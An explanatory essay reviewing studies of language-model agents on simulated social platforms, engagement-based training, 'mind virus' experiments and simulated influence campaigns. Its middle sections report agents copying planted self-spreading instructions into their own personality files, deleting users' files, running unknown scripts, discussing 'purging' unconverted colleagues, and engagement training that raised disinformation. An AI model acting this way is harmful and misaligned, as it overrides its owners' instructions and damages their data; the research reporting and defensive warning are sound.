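Baumann and Starnini's agents could share a post but not start following its author. On a real platform, a repost also introduces the author to new readers. Some of them follow the author and see the next post, so each cascade changes the network through which later ones spread. Researchers have built simulated platforms that include this step, mostly to study people, using language models in place of human users.

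### From a simulated town to a million accounts

The method goes back to *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper in which Park and colleagues gave 25 agents memories and plans and placed them in a simulated town. Chirper, a site resembling X on which every account is an agent, opened in April 2023. It had more than 45,000 accounts by July, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can imitate either X or Reddit with up to a million agents.

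Yang's team used the simulated platform to repeat an experiment on herding. They gave some Reddit comments a like before any agent had seen them, gave others a dislike, and left the rest alone. After an early like, the agents voted much as people had in the original experiment. After an early dislike, people had tended to push the score back up, while the agents added more dislikes or withheld likes.

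Some of this difference may come from the ranking rule, which OASIS takes from Reddit:

score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × t / 45,000

Here u is the number of upvotes, d the number of downvotes, and t the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date in 2005. Among posts with more upvotes than downvotes, a post with ten times the net votes of another ranks equally with it if it is 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, older. The second term becomes negative as soon as downvotes outnumber upvotes. A single early downvote therefore puts a new post below every post with a neutral or positive balance, where few agents are likely to see it and vote it back up.

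### A platform with three actions

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether the familiar faults of social media would appear on a very simple platform. They created 500 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. They based each agent's persona on the age, income, education, religion, party and interests of a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large US survey. A language model then added an occupation and hobbies and turned the result into a profile.

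At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks an agent at random and shows it ten posts. Five come from accounts it follows. The other five come from accounts it doesn't follow, and posts with more reposts are more likely to appear. The agent can repost one of the ten or write a post about a news headline. If it reposts, it sees the author's profile and follower count and decides whether to follow.

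Three patterns emerged. The first was partisan clustering, which the researchers measured with the E–I index:

E–I index = (links between parties − links within parties) ÷ (links between parties + links within parties)

Over five runs, an average of only 8 per cent of links between accounts crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of accounts had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in followers, and in one run it was only 0.01.

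Larooij and Törnberg attribute the patterns to a loop between reposts and follows. Agents repost what appeals to them politically, the reposts bring the author new followers, and those followers add more reposts. They conclude that the faults can arise without a recommendation algorithm. The main simulation can't establish this, because it uses repost counts to choose half of every feed. The version in which they removed that rule is a better test.

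### Six changes to the platform

The researchers tried six changes, one at a time. Four affected how the platform chose the five posts from accounts an agent didn't follow, and the other two hid information from agents.

| Change | Most followers | Most reposts of a post | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | – | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Much less unequal attention | Larger advantage for partisan accounts |
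| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Less unequal attention | None clear |
| Favour the opposing party | 188 | 181 | Very little | None clear |
| Favour "bridging" posts | 168 | 180 | More links between parties, smaller advantage for partisan accounts | Slightly more unequal attention overall |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Very little | None clear |
| Hide profiles | 192 | 200 | Very little | Slightly more unequal attention overall |

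Chronological order had the largest effect. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account gets the same amount and close to 1 when one account gets everything, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Much of the inequality therefore came from ranking by popularity. Partisan clustering did not fall, so it must have come from the agents' own choices about what to repost and whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that partisan accounts gained because extreme posts stand out more in a chronological feed, but they did not test this.

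Bridging algorithms usually favour posts that people on both sides of a political divide like. In this simulation, the platform instead favoured posts that an automated classifier rated highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. The share of links between parties grew from 8 to 13 per cent, raising the E–I index to −0.74. The same few high-scoring posts then took up much of the available space, so attention became more unequal.

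Hiding the counts made agents less selective. They followed the author after 81.5 per cent of reposts, up from 73.6 per cent. Attention remained concentrated because the platform still used the hidden counts to choose which posts to show, so popular posts continued to get more exposure. In the song experiment, by contrast, visible counts changed every model's choices.

Larooij and Törnberg regard the effects as upper limits because they made each change more extreme than a company probably would. But the four ranking changes did not affect the five posts from followed accounts, so a platform that reordered the whole feed might see larger effects.

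Popularity can also help a post by moving it up the page. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) measured how a post's position affected engagement among 13,835 OASIS agents, which also ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent saw 40 posts at a time, newest first. The top three positions received 70 per cent of all likes, comments, reposts and follows, averaging about 29 times as much engagement per position as the rest. Agents engaged with news 0.23 times per visit when two news posts were placed at random positions, and 1.62 times when the two posts were placed first and third.

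Whether a post was news made no difference at the very top of the feed, so a ranking loop could be strong among such agents. However, most models in the song experiment chose almost evenly from a list of 48 titles. Position may matter more when a model must choose its actions for a whole feed in one answer, as it had to here.

### How much depended on the personas

The main objection to these simulations is that the agents act out a model's stereotypes of partisans. Each persona is built from a person's survey answers on many subjects, including ones people rarely think about. The answers are rewritten as statements such as "You hate Donald Trump", and the model reads all of them before every decision.

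Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) later tested this objection in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. They first gave the agents a questionnaire, before any of them had interacted. The gap between the agents' ratings of the two parties was 15 points wider, on a 100-point scale, than among the survey respondents they represented. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats.

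The researchers then reran the platform with shorter personas, removing first the lists of people and groups each agent loved or hated, then its party, then its past vote. The personas kept the agent's ideology, demographics and the problems it considered most important. With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. Removing the lists and the party produced the largest change, and removing all three items brought the share of cross-party links close to the 21.5 per cent that an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter. Partisan agents' advantage in reposts also shrank. The results were consistent across four models and two ways of choosing posts.

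Partisan clustering and the advantage of partisan accounts depended heavily on a few lines in the prompt. Michailidis and colleagues did not measure inequality of attention, but the chronological feed suggests that it depended more on ranking than on the prompt. They don't claim to have found the correct persona. No version matched all the human data, and legislators are not typical users.

The format of a persona can affect a simulation's results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues simulated 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation and measured how much they kept to others who shared their opinion (0 means no preference). Rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose changed this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations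 Without Robustness Audits* (2026), showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised the measure from 0.247 to 0.277. In the later paper, the effect of feed size on that model was 0.001 and not statistically significant.

Results also depended on the model in another reproduction. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) rebuilt a different echo-chamber simulation and reproduced its main result, that agents became more polarized and more like their neighbours. When Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-4o-mini, opinions still moved, but neighbours no longer became more alike in the same way.

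Other errors understate conflict. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points to simulations in which models trained to be helpful and harmless drifted towards consensus where people would have kept arguing. Simulated users can also influence each other too little. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation of a Facebook experiment that tested a message about voting. The message affected users who only saw related posts by friends much less than it had in the real experiment.

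Simulated feeds are rarely compared with experiments on people. Larooij and Törnberg's review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that researchers had paid too little attention to validation. Li, Wertz and colleagues did compare their simulation with a field experiment on YouTube. Each percentage point of extra news in the feed raised the share of engagement that went to news by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the simulation and by 1.4 points in the experiment. The comparison didn't cover the effect of a post's position in the feed, which the researchers think may be inflated in the simulation because a model reads the whole feed as one text while a person scrolls.

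In reply to such concerns, Larooij and Törnberg say that they wanted a minimal model that reproduces broad patterns rather than realistic individuals, and that two other models gave similar patterns. They describe the findings as a starting point for further research. This is a fair defence of the claim that reposts and follows can produce these faults, but it doesn't show that they do so on human platforms, because personas with strong enough opinions would form partisan clusters on almost any platform that lets agents choose whom to follow.

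### When the users are agents

The objection is much weaker if researchers want to know how agents behave, because the model's stereotypes are then part of what they are measuring. If an owner writes "You hate Republicans" in a personality file, the agent may well avoid Republican accounts on a real site as it did in the simulation. Michailidis and colleagues found that removing the partisan lines from the agents' public profiles had little effect on clustering, while removing them from the private instructions had a large effect. Moderators who see only profiles may therefore miss the main cause of clustering.

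The sensitivity that Ye and colleagues found is still a problem because a simulation predicts the behaviour of real agents only if it uses similar models, instructions and feeds. Few owners are likely to give an agent a persona based on an election survey.

On Chirper, owners write their agents' descriptions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents, from April 2023 to May 2024, and found that they were 1.91 times as likely to follow accounts whose posts already resembled their own. The site probably didn't tell them to, since *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers a later period, found no rules about social behaviour in its prompts. Some clustering therefore seems to occur without partisan personas, though it is far weaker than the near-total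 separation in the simulations.

The similarity of connected agents' posts also rose about sixfold over a year, even among 4,805 agents that started with no description. Hashemi and Macy interpret this as social influence, which would make it evidence of an imitation loop, but it could also reflect the whole site drifting towards the same subjects. On Moltbook, commenting on a post had no detectable effect on what an agent wrote afterwards. However, a comment there was usually a single contact, while an agent on Chirper could follow the same accounts for months.

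### Engagement as a training signal

In all these simulations, engagement changes which posts an agent sees or whom it follows, but the model behind the agent stays the same. If a platform stops ranking by reposts, the ranking loop stops too. A different loop arises when developers use engagement to train the model. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect is present on every account and platform that uses the model, and hiding the votes would not undo it.

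El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in this way. For each of 1,024 news articles, the model wrote two competing social media posts. Twenty simulated users, all running on GPT-4o-mini with different personas, read both posts, commented on them and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to make the majority's choice more likely. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the users' comments:

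loss = −log P(winning post | article) − sum over 20 users of log P(user's comments | article, both posts)

P is the probability the model assigns to a text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked each post against its article for disinformation.

The paper's summary reports that a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen with text feedback. The engagement figure means that its posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be an even match. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts to 49, even though the prompts told the model to stay truthful. One of these posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78.

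The other results are more mixed. El and Zou repeated the experiment with users whose personas consisted of demographic details instead of biographies.

| Simulated users | Model | Training | Comparisons won | Change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices only | 55.4% | +139% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | +189% |
| Biographies | Llama | Choices only | 52.8% | −15% |
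| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | −29% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Choices only | 52.4% | −12% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 55.7% | +77% |
| Demographics | Llama | Choices only | 55.1% | −25% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 55.8% | −3% |

Every model trained for engagement won more often than its untrained version, but disinformation increased in only three of the eight cases, all with Qwen.

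The rates are also uncertain. Before learning from either audience, the Qwen model had a rate of 1.66 per cent in the first experiment and 2.70 per cent in the second. Chance differences between batches of posts could explain some of the smaller changes in the table, but probably not the near-tripling for Qwen. When people checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on social media posts, they agreed with 18. One of the ten posts that GPT-4o had passed contained disinformation, so the true rates could be several times higher.

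Real readers might punish invented details more than the simulated users did, since the simulated users saw only the posts, not the articles. El and Zou tested only one of their models on people, which wrote sales pitches, not social media posts. People preferred its pitches to the untrained model's 56 per cent of the time, close to the figure for simulated customers. They point out that simulated customers would be a realistic audience for a model that sells to other agents. The same reasoning applies to a site where agents do most of the voting.

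The experiment ran the loop only once. The models wrote posts, learned from the choices and took a test, but the researchers did not use the trained models' new posts for another round of training. Disinformation might keep rising over further rounds, or level off once invented details stopped winning votes. Most agents on public sites are not in such a loop, because their owners rent a model and cannot retrain it after each vote. An agent can approximate the loop by noting in its memory file which of its posts did well and writing more like them, but on Moltbook upvotes had no visible effect of this kind.

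## Ideas that agents pass on: the "mind virus" experiments

Agents can also pass ideas on through the files they keep between sessions. *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 paper by Vassilis Papadopoulos, McNair Shah, Sam Zimmerman and Jack Lindsey, tests how far an idea can travel this way. The researchers define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on. A mind virus may also have other effects, as a biological virus has symptoms.

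The definition excludes much of what spreads on a feed, including ordinary imitation, because an agent that writes one more post on a popular theme hasn't adopted a goal of recruiting anyone. Earlier researchers had spread malicious instructions through shared databases that copy incoming text automatically. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would do the copying themselves if another agent openly tried to persuade them.

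### Six agents on a coding project

The first experiment had six agents, each running for 30 turns. Five were ordinary coding agents that took tasks from a queue, edited files in a shared workspace and could message one another. The sixth had instructions to spread a belief and could only send private messages. Two of the beliefs were harmless (whale conservation and the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of AI over humans and the supremacy of one country). The researchers had refined the wording in automated trials, so these were not messages an agent came up with during its work.

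Shortly before the end, the program warned the coding agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them one more turn to save what mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each agent's private memory file and scored it from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. For whale conservation, retelling a story about whales earned a 1, while a 3 required the agent to take up the cause itself, for example by designing a tool for whale research. The researchers had also tried judging whole transcripts, which gave noisy results, and questioning the agents afterwards, which confused some models.

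The strict threshold was sensible because the standard prompt told every agent to record "ideas from teammates", so a mention in the file was weak evidence that the agent believed the idea. But the score measures conviction better than transmission. An agent that forwarded the whale story to everyone without comment would get only a 1.

Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the idea of AI dominance, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The idea of AI welfare spread among agents on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents failed to write to the memory file. Some of this adoption may have been shallow, since the published sample of GPT-5.4's notes on AI welfare reads more like the minutes of a debate than a statement of belief.

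Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. In most runs the planted agent could message all five others. When it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the rest, adoption was low. Much of the success in the fully connected team therefore came from one persistent agent contacting everyone, while the other agents did little to pass the idea on.

Harmful beliefs also led to apparent collusion. Gemini agents discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues that had not converted, and agents that had started without the belief did this among themselves too. The researchers call the behaviour emergent. However, at least some of the planted prompts told the first agent to treat holdouts as disobedient, so the other agents may have picked up the hostility from the message itself. Serious actions were rare. In 1 of 20 trials with the AI dominance belief, an agent sent a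 command to the service that stores the cloud machine's settings.

### A chain of brief meetings

The second experiment is closer to how strangers' agents meet online. Each agent has its own isolated machine, with files modelled on OpenClaw's and almost no history. The program connects two agents, gives each ten turns, and lets them decide whether to exchange messages. Then it wipes their conversation, connects agents that took up the idea to new agents, and repeats the process.

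An idea can survive the wipe only in a file, and it matters which file. The program inserts the personality file, SOUL.md, into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. The model sees other files, including MEMORY.md, only when the agent opens them. The agent can edit all of these files, including SOUL.md.

The memory loop starts when a carrier begins a session with the idea in its personality file and sends the text to the agent it meets. If that agent is persuaded, it copies the text into its own personality file. When it starts its next session, the stranger's text is part of its instructions and has the same standing as the owner's wishes. The agent has no memory of how the text got there.

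The table shows what happened when carriers of four ideas met new agents. The last column gives the success rate excluding meetings where the carrier caused the failure, usually by never raising the subject.

| Carrier | Passed it on | Carrier failed | New agent failed to adopt | Success when carrier tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| Idea saved in personality file | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
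| Idea saved only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

Carriers that kept the idea in other files could still persuade others fairly often, but they seldom tried. About 88 per cent of carriers had it in the personality file, so the average carrier converted roughly half the agents it met:

0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17% ≈ 50%

The loop gain is this rate multiplied by the number of new agents each carrier meets. The idea grows if carriers each meet more than two new agents at a rate of 50 per cent, or more than about six at 17 per cent. Making the personality file read-only might therefore slow the spread a good deal, though Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test this. Agents that chose another file may also have been less convinced to begin with.

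These rates are a better measure of how easily an idea spreads than the length of the chains. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step, typically 20, divided among the surviving carriers. With 20 meetings, an idea that spreads in only 10 per cent of them on average still has an 88 per cent chance of surviving the step (1 − 0.9²⁰). A chain of ten or twenty steps can therefore make an idea seem more contagious than it is.

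### What survives the retelling

Many beliefs changed as they spread. One message about AI rights became a general promise to treat other minds as real. A message about American dominance became a note that agents depend on Linux and standard computer chips. Each agent reworded the idea, often into a form it found easier to accept, and blended it with the helpful tone of OpenClaw's default personality file. The weaker versions spread just as well as the originals. Beliefs lasted longest when agents copied the text word for word.

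The researchers asked carriers indirect questions to see how much of a belief remained. For example, they asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated agents, and a carrier of the AI welfare message replied that it was "not the right mind" to advise on this.

The four ideas in the table were actions rather than beliefs: creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly labelling the user's code, running an installation script from an unknown source, and deleting the user's files. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Their rates of spread dropped slightly at first and then stayed fairly steady.

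Haiku's results complicate the finding that harmless ideas spread more readily. Haiku never passed on any of the harmful ideologies, and a fifth action, leaking secrets, failed completely with it. Yet Haiku agents deleted a user's research notes, budget and access keys because the message described them as rubbish left by a previous user. The model seems to have resisted harm that it recognized, which is less reassuring than resistance to harm in general, since anyone who wants to spread a harmful action will try to disguise it.

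The researchers also let the four actions run for 20 steps to see whether the messages would evolve. Some versions of the advertisement and the installation message spread better than the originals. This would be natural selection on a small scale, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested each surviving version in 50 meetings, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and the best result among several versions tends to overstate how well that version spreads.

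### Which agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the message in the chain. Even the first agent, which had the message planted in its personality file, refused to spread it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its personality file was empty. Both models treated self-copying instructions as inherently dangerous.

GPT-5.4, however, was about as susceptible as Haiku, although it had rejected AI dominance in the coding team. Newer and more capable models mostly resisted, but capability alone did not predict which ones would. The comparison also favours the models that resisted, because the researchers had developed the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet was the only resistant model they then developed messages against, and those messages also failed.

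Even with the same model, an agent's susceptibility depended on its situation. Agents with an empty personality file and nothing to do were the most susceptible. Giving them coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because carriers worked on leftover project files and didn't mention the idea. A vivid personality didn't protect agents. One with a pirate persona installed the script, saved the whole message in its personality file and reported back in pirate dialect. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them noticeably more suspicious of what they received.

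Many agents on Moltbook had the default personality file and no job on the site other than taking part. These results suggest that they should be fairly easy targets, except that they knew they were on a social network.

### The same messages in a feed

To test a feed directly, Papadopoulos and colleagues built Clawstagram, a private imitation of Moltbook, and six agents filled it with posts and comments. A new agent then browsed the site, where the planted message was the latest post. If the agent saved the idea to its files, the program wiped its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and added new posts. The agent could then write its own post, which became the planted message for the next agent.

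Some posts persuaded the first reader, but no message spread from that reader's post to a second reader, even when the idea was harmless and the agents' personality files were empty. The first readers' posts diluted the message too much. One original post asked newcomers to take three simple steps as part of a welcome custom. The agent that adopted the custom wrote a long reflection on arriving as a process, in the style of the philosophical posts around it, and mentioned the steps only in passing.

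The researchers had more success when they added ordinary malware. They changed the installation script to overwrite the agent's personality file, so the agent no longer had to copy anything faithfully. Posts by Gemini 3 Flash agents then got the next agent to run the script about 60 per cent of the time. The rate was about 5 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the message did not work on Haiku. The researchers tested only one step of this spread.

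A feed can expose an idea to many more agents than a private meeting can, and the experiment could not reproduce that reach. If 1,000 agents read a post, the gain reaches one when just one of them adopts the idea and publishes an equally effective post. Trials with a few agents at a time would almost certainly miss a rate of one in 1,000.

For a test at that scale, the researchers searched 1.4 million posts on Moltbook itself, published up to 18 March 2026, and discarded half as token-minting spam. They used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed intended to spread themselves. For each, they looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

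The clearest case was an invitation for agents to post in a community called m/askmoltys, add the same invitation to all their future posts and save that rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at synchronized times wrote most of the posts about it. A few other agents followed the invitation, but nearly all other posting about it stopped when the seven accounts did. The researchers concluded that the message had spread at most one step beyond those accounts. There was more independent activity around Crustafarianism, but one agent wrote most of those posts.

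The search covered posts but not comments, and it looked for explicit requests to spread something, so it would have missed an idea like *isnād*, which other agents took up in thousands of posts and comments without any such request. On Moltbook, at least, a useful idea seems to have spread further than messages containing requests to spread them.

### A warning in the instructions

The most effective defence was to add one paragraph to the personality file, warning the agent that some agents had picked up self-spreading ideas and telling it not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. The researchers used the first version they generated, and it stopped all four actions. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to delete the message from its own file.

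They then tried to find messages that would work on Haiku agents with the warning. After more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond one step. In a few cases the agent carried out the action but refused to pass the message on, which is enough to end a chain. One subtler message, which presented the request as a practical tip, spread one step about 5 per cent of the time.

A warning can also protect agents that don't have it. If a share w of agents are immune, the gain falls in proportion:

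gain = new agents met × success rate × (1 − w)

With a success rate of 50 per cent and four meetings per carrier, the gain is 2, and warning half the agents reduces it to 1. With ten meetings, the gain is 5, and 80 per cent of agents need the warning to reduce it to 1. The real thresholds may be lower because warned agents sometimes cure carriers.

The warning works because the successful messages contained an explicit request to spread them. It would do nothing about an imitation or ranking loop, in which posts contain no such request. It may also lead agents to refuse legitimate requests, since people often have good reasons to ask an agent to do something and tell its colleagues. The experiments didn't measure how often warned agents refuse these requests.

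### Why the messages sound alike

Most of the messages in these experiments had a peculiar style, whatever their subject. They dwelt on consciousness and surviving memory wipes, called agents "nodes", and used words like "resonance", "echoes" and "frequencies". Someone who found this vocabulary on a hundred accounts might well conclude that the accounts had picked it up from one another.

The researchers checked whether the style appeared because it helped messages spread. They compared messages that had done well in trials with fresh ones written by the model Kimi K2.5. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96 per cent of the fresh messages and 99 per cent of the successful ones. Resonance appeared in 29 per cent of the fresh messages and 22 per cent of the successful ones. Selection had hardly changed these figures, so most of the style must have come from the model that wrote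 the messages. Part of it came from the request, since consciousness and persistence fell to 53 per cent when the researchers removed references to memory wipes and similar cues from it.

Other models had similar habits, except Llama 3.3 70B, which used the theme of consciousness in only 1 per cent of its messages. Removing the style made harmful beliefs spread less well on average, so the style probably helps them spread a little, but some plain messages also spread.

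Models also drift towards these subjects when nobody has planted a message. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card describing the behaviour of Claude Opus 4. It reported that two copies of the model left to talk freely tended to end up on spiritual themes. In a passage reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, the company calls this tendency "remarkably strong and unexpected" and says it had not trained for it. One of its researchers recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that practically every conversation turned to consciousness almost at once, then to gratitude, and finally to something like bliss. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, before they reached the bliss stage.

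One explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that training leaves the model with a slight bias, which grows as the model builds on its own output. Suppose each turn has a 5 per cent chance of bringing up consciousness, and the conversation then stays on that topic. After 20 turns, 64 per cent of conversations would be about consciousness (1 − 0.95²⁰), although a single reply would rarely show the bias.

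Different models drift to different places, as we would expect if training sets the direction. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (aryaj, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model. Claude talked about its own experience and then said goodbye at great length. GPT-5.2 designed procedures and kept refining them. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that were asked to discuss climbing ended up repeating a line about gym grades to each other. Versions of the open model OLMo saved at different stages of training also drifted differently. One early version repeated stock phrases about being helpful, while some later ones exchanged short meditative lines.

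The topics Claude drifts toward have changed from one model to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes an Anthropic test with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35 per cent of Opus 4's. The most common topic was performativity for Opus 4.6 and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview.

Shared training can therefore explain why agents that never met write about the same things. Feedback still matters, because two copies of a model in conversation form a reply loop, and the late stages of the drift appear only after many turns. Few Moltbook threads lasted that long. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that in an imitation of these threads, Claude agents drifted to the topic of consciousness after about turn 20. The site's many posts on the topic more likely reflect what the models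 tend to write about from the start, together with personality files that mention waking up without memories. A word such as "resonance", unlike *isnād*, is therefore poor evidence that one agent influenced another.

### A real but limited risk

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Building one takes a lot of work, and it may fail on a different model. On a public forum, an attacker could more easily flood the site with automated posts than persuade agents to write them. In a coding team that shares one machine, an attacker who controls one agent already has access to everything.

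For public feeds, their verdict seems right, and the chain experiment probably overstates the danger. It gave each carrier up to ten turns with a newcomer that had little else to do, while an agent reading a feed sees a post at most once, among dozens of others. The agents could also edit their own system prompts, which some real systems may not allow.

The effect of engineering the messages is harder to judge. Ordinary agents would probably write less infectious ones, but a determined attacker might write more infectious ones, since the researchers did not use the best known methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Self-spreading messages can also arise without an attacker. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, Grok and Claude Sonnet were left to talk freely, and they invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a message asking any AI that read it to take up the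 idea. Nobody tested whether other agents would have done so.

The risk could be greater inside companies, where agents have reason to trust one another and only a few of them deal with outsiders. A message that spreads itself might be the only way to reach an agent several steps away that has valuable permissions. The message would also be hard to remove, because deleting a forum post doesn't delete the copies that agents have saved on their owners' machines, and one agent that still had a copy could start the spread again.

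## Coordination among agents in a simulated influence campaign

A self-spreading message has to persuade every agent it reaches, but someone running an influence campaign can give all the agents the same goal at the start. Their accounts will then praise the same candidate and reshare one another's posts, which is what people usually mean when they accuse accounts of colluding. Agents can also come to act alike in other ways, and the results look much the same from outside.

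### Three ways to end up alike

Suppose twenty agents post about a flood and all use the hashtag #FloodRelief. They may run on the same model, which tends to produce that hashtag, so each would have chosen it alone and there is no coordination. Or they may have started with several hashtags and switched to whichever they saw most often, until only one was left. They would then have formed a convention by influencing one another, though none was trying to help another. Or the agents may be a team whose members deliberately support one another, resharing a teammate's post when they would ignore the same post from a stranger.

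A baseline of agents running independently can reveal a shared preference, but it can't distinguish a convention from a team, since both depend on contact between agents. Looking at whom the agents favour can help, because a team's members mainly support each other, while a convention can spread through anyone who uses it.

### Conventions without a plan

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, watched conventions form in groups of 24 agents. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its own last five games, and its prompt didn't mention a wider group. Each group ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama.

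Every group settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all models except Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents took about as long. Sometimes the result just reflected a preference the agents already shared. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A in their first game, before they had any memory, and the groups converged on A.

In other cases, a group had a preference that its members lacked. Choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M in 50.8 per cent of first games, which is not significantly different from half. By the third game, they picked M 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups tended to settle on it.

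The bias toward M came from how agents reacted to their experiences. Agents that played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while agents that played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The published probabilities imply that this asymmetry accounts for almost four fifths of the bias at the third game. After that, the bias grew mainly through a feedback loop. Agents that had just succeeded with a letter repeated it 99.4 per cent of the time, so each extra agent playing M made M more likely to succeed and to be played again.

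Someone who tested these agents one at a time and found no preference for M, but then saw a whole group using it, might wrongly suspect that somebody had promoted it.

The researchers then added promoters, which always played the letter the group had not settled on, like the stubborn agents in Passaro and colleagues' simulations. The share of promoters needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, a majority, with Llama 2. It took more promoters to replace the letter a group was inclined to favour than to replace the other one, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any promoters. Most groups had only 30 rounds to change, so some of the higher thresholds might be lower in a longer game.

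A small team could change the vocabulary of a large group if the model is already biased towards the new word, but might achieve very little if it isn't. The effect would probably be weaker on a public feed, because agents don't get points there for using the same word as a stranger, although likes may sometimes act as a similar reward.

### Ten campaign agents and forty others

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied deliberate support on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten agents had instructions to act as state-sponsored operators, promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's views and half opposed. All fifty ran on Llama 3.3 70B. At each of 50 steps, an agent saw up to 100 posts,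 half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from others. It could then post, comment, reshare, follow or stay silent.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents had a common goal but didn't know who else shared it. In the second, their prompts also named their teammates. In the third, they knew their teammates and met in private every five steps. At these meetings, they reviewed how their posts had done and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then picked the five most popular ideas as the plan for everyone.

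| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Voting | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | – |
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Resharing overlap | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Original posts with the hashtag, all agents | 42% | 47% | 54% | – |

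Density is the share of possible links within the group that exist. A link means that one agent has commented on or reshared another's post. Text similarity measures how close posts are in meaning, and resharing overlap measures how far two agents reshare the same posts. A score of 1 on either of these two measures is a perfect match.

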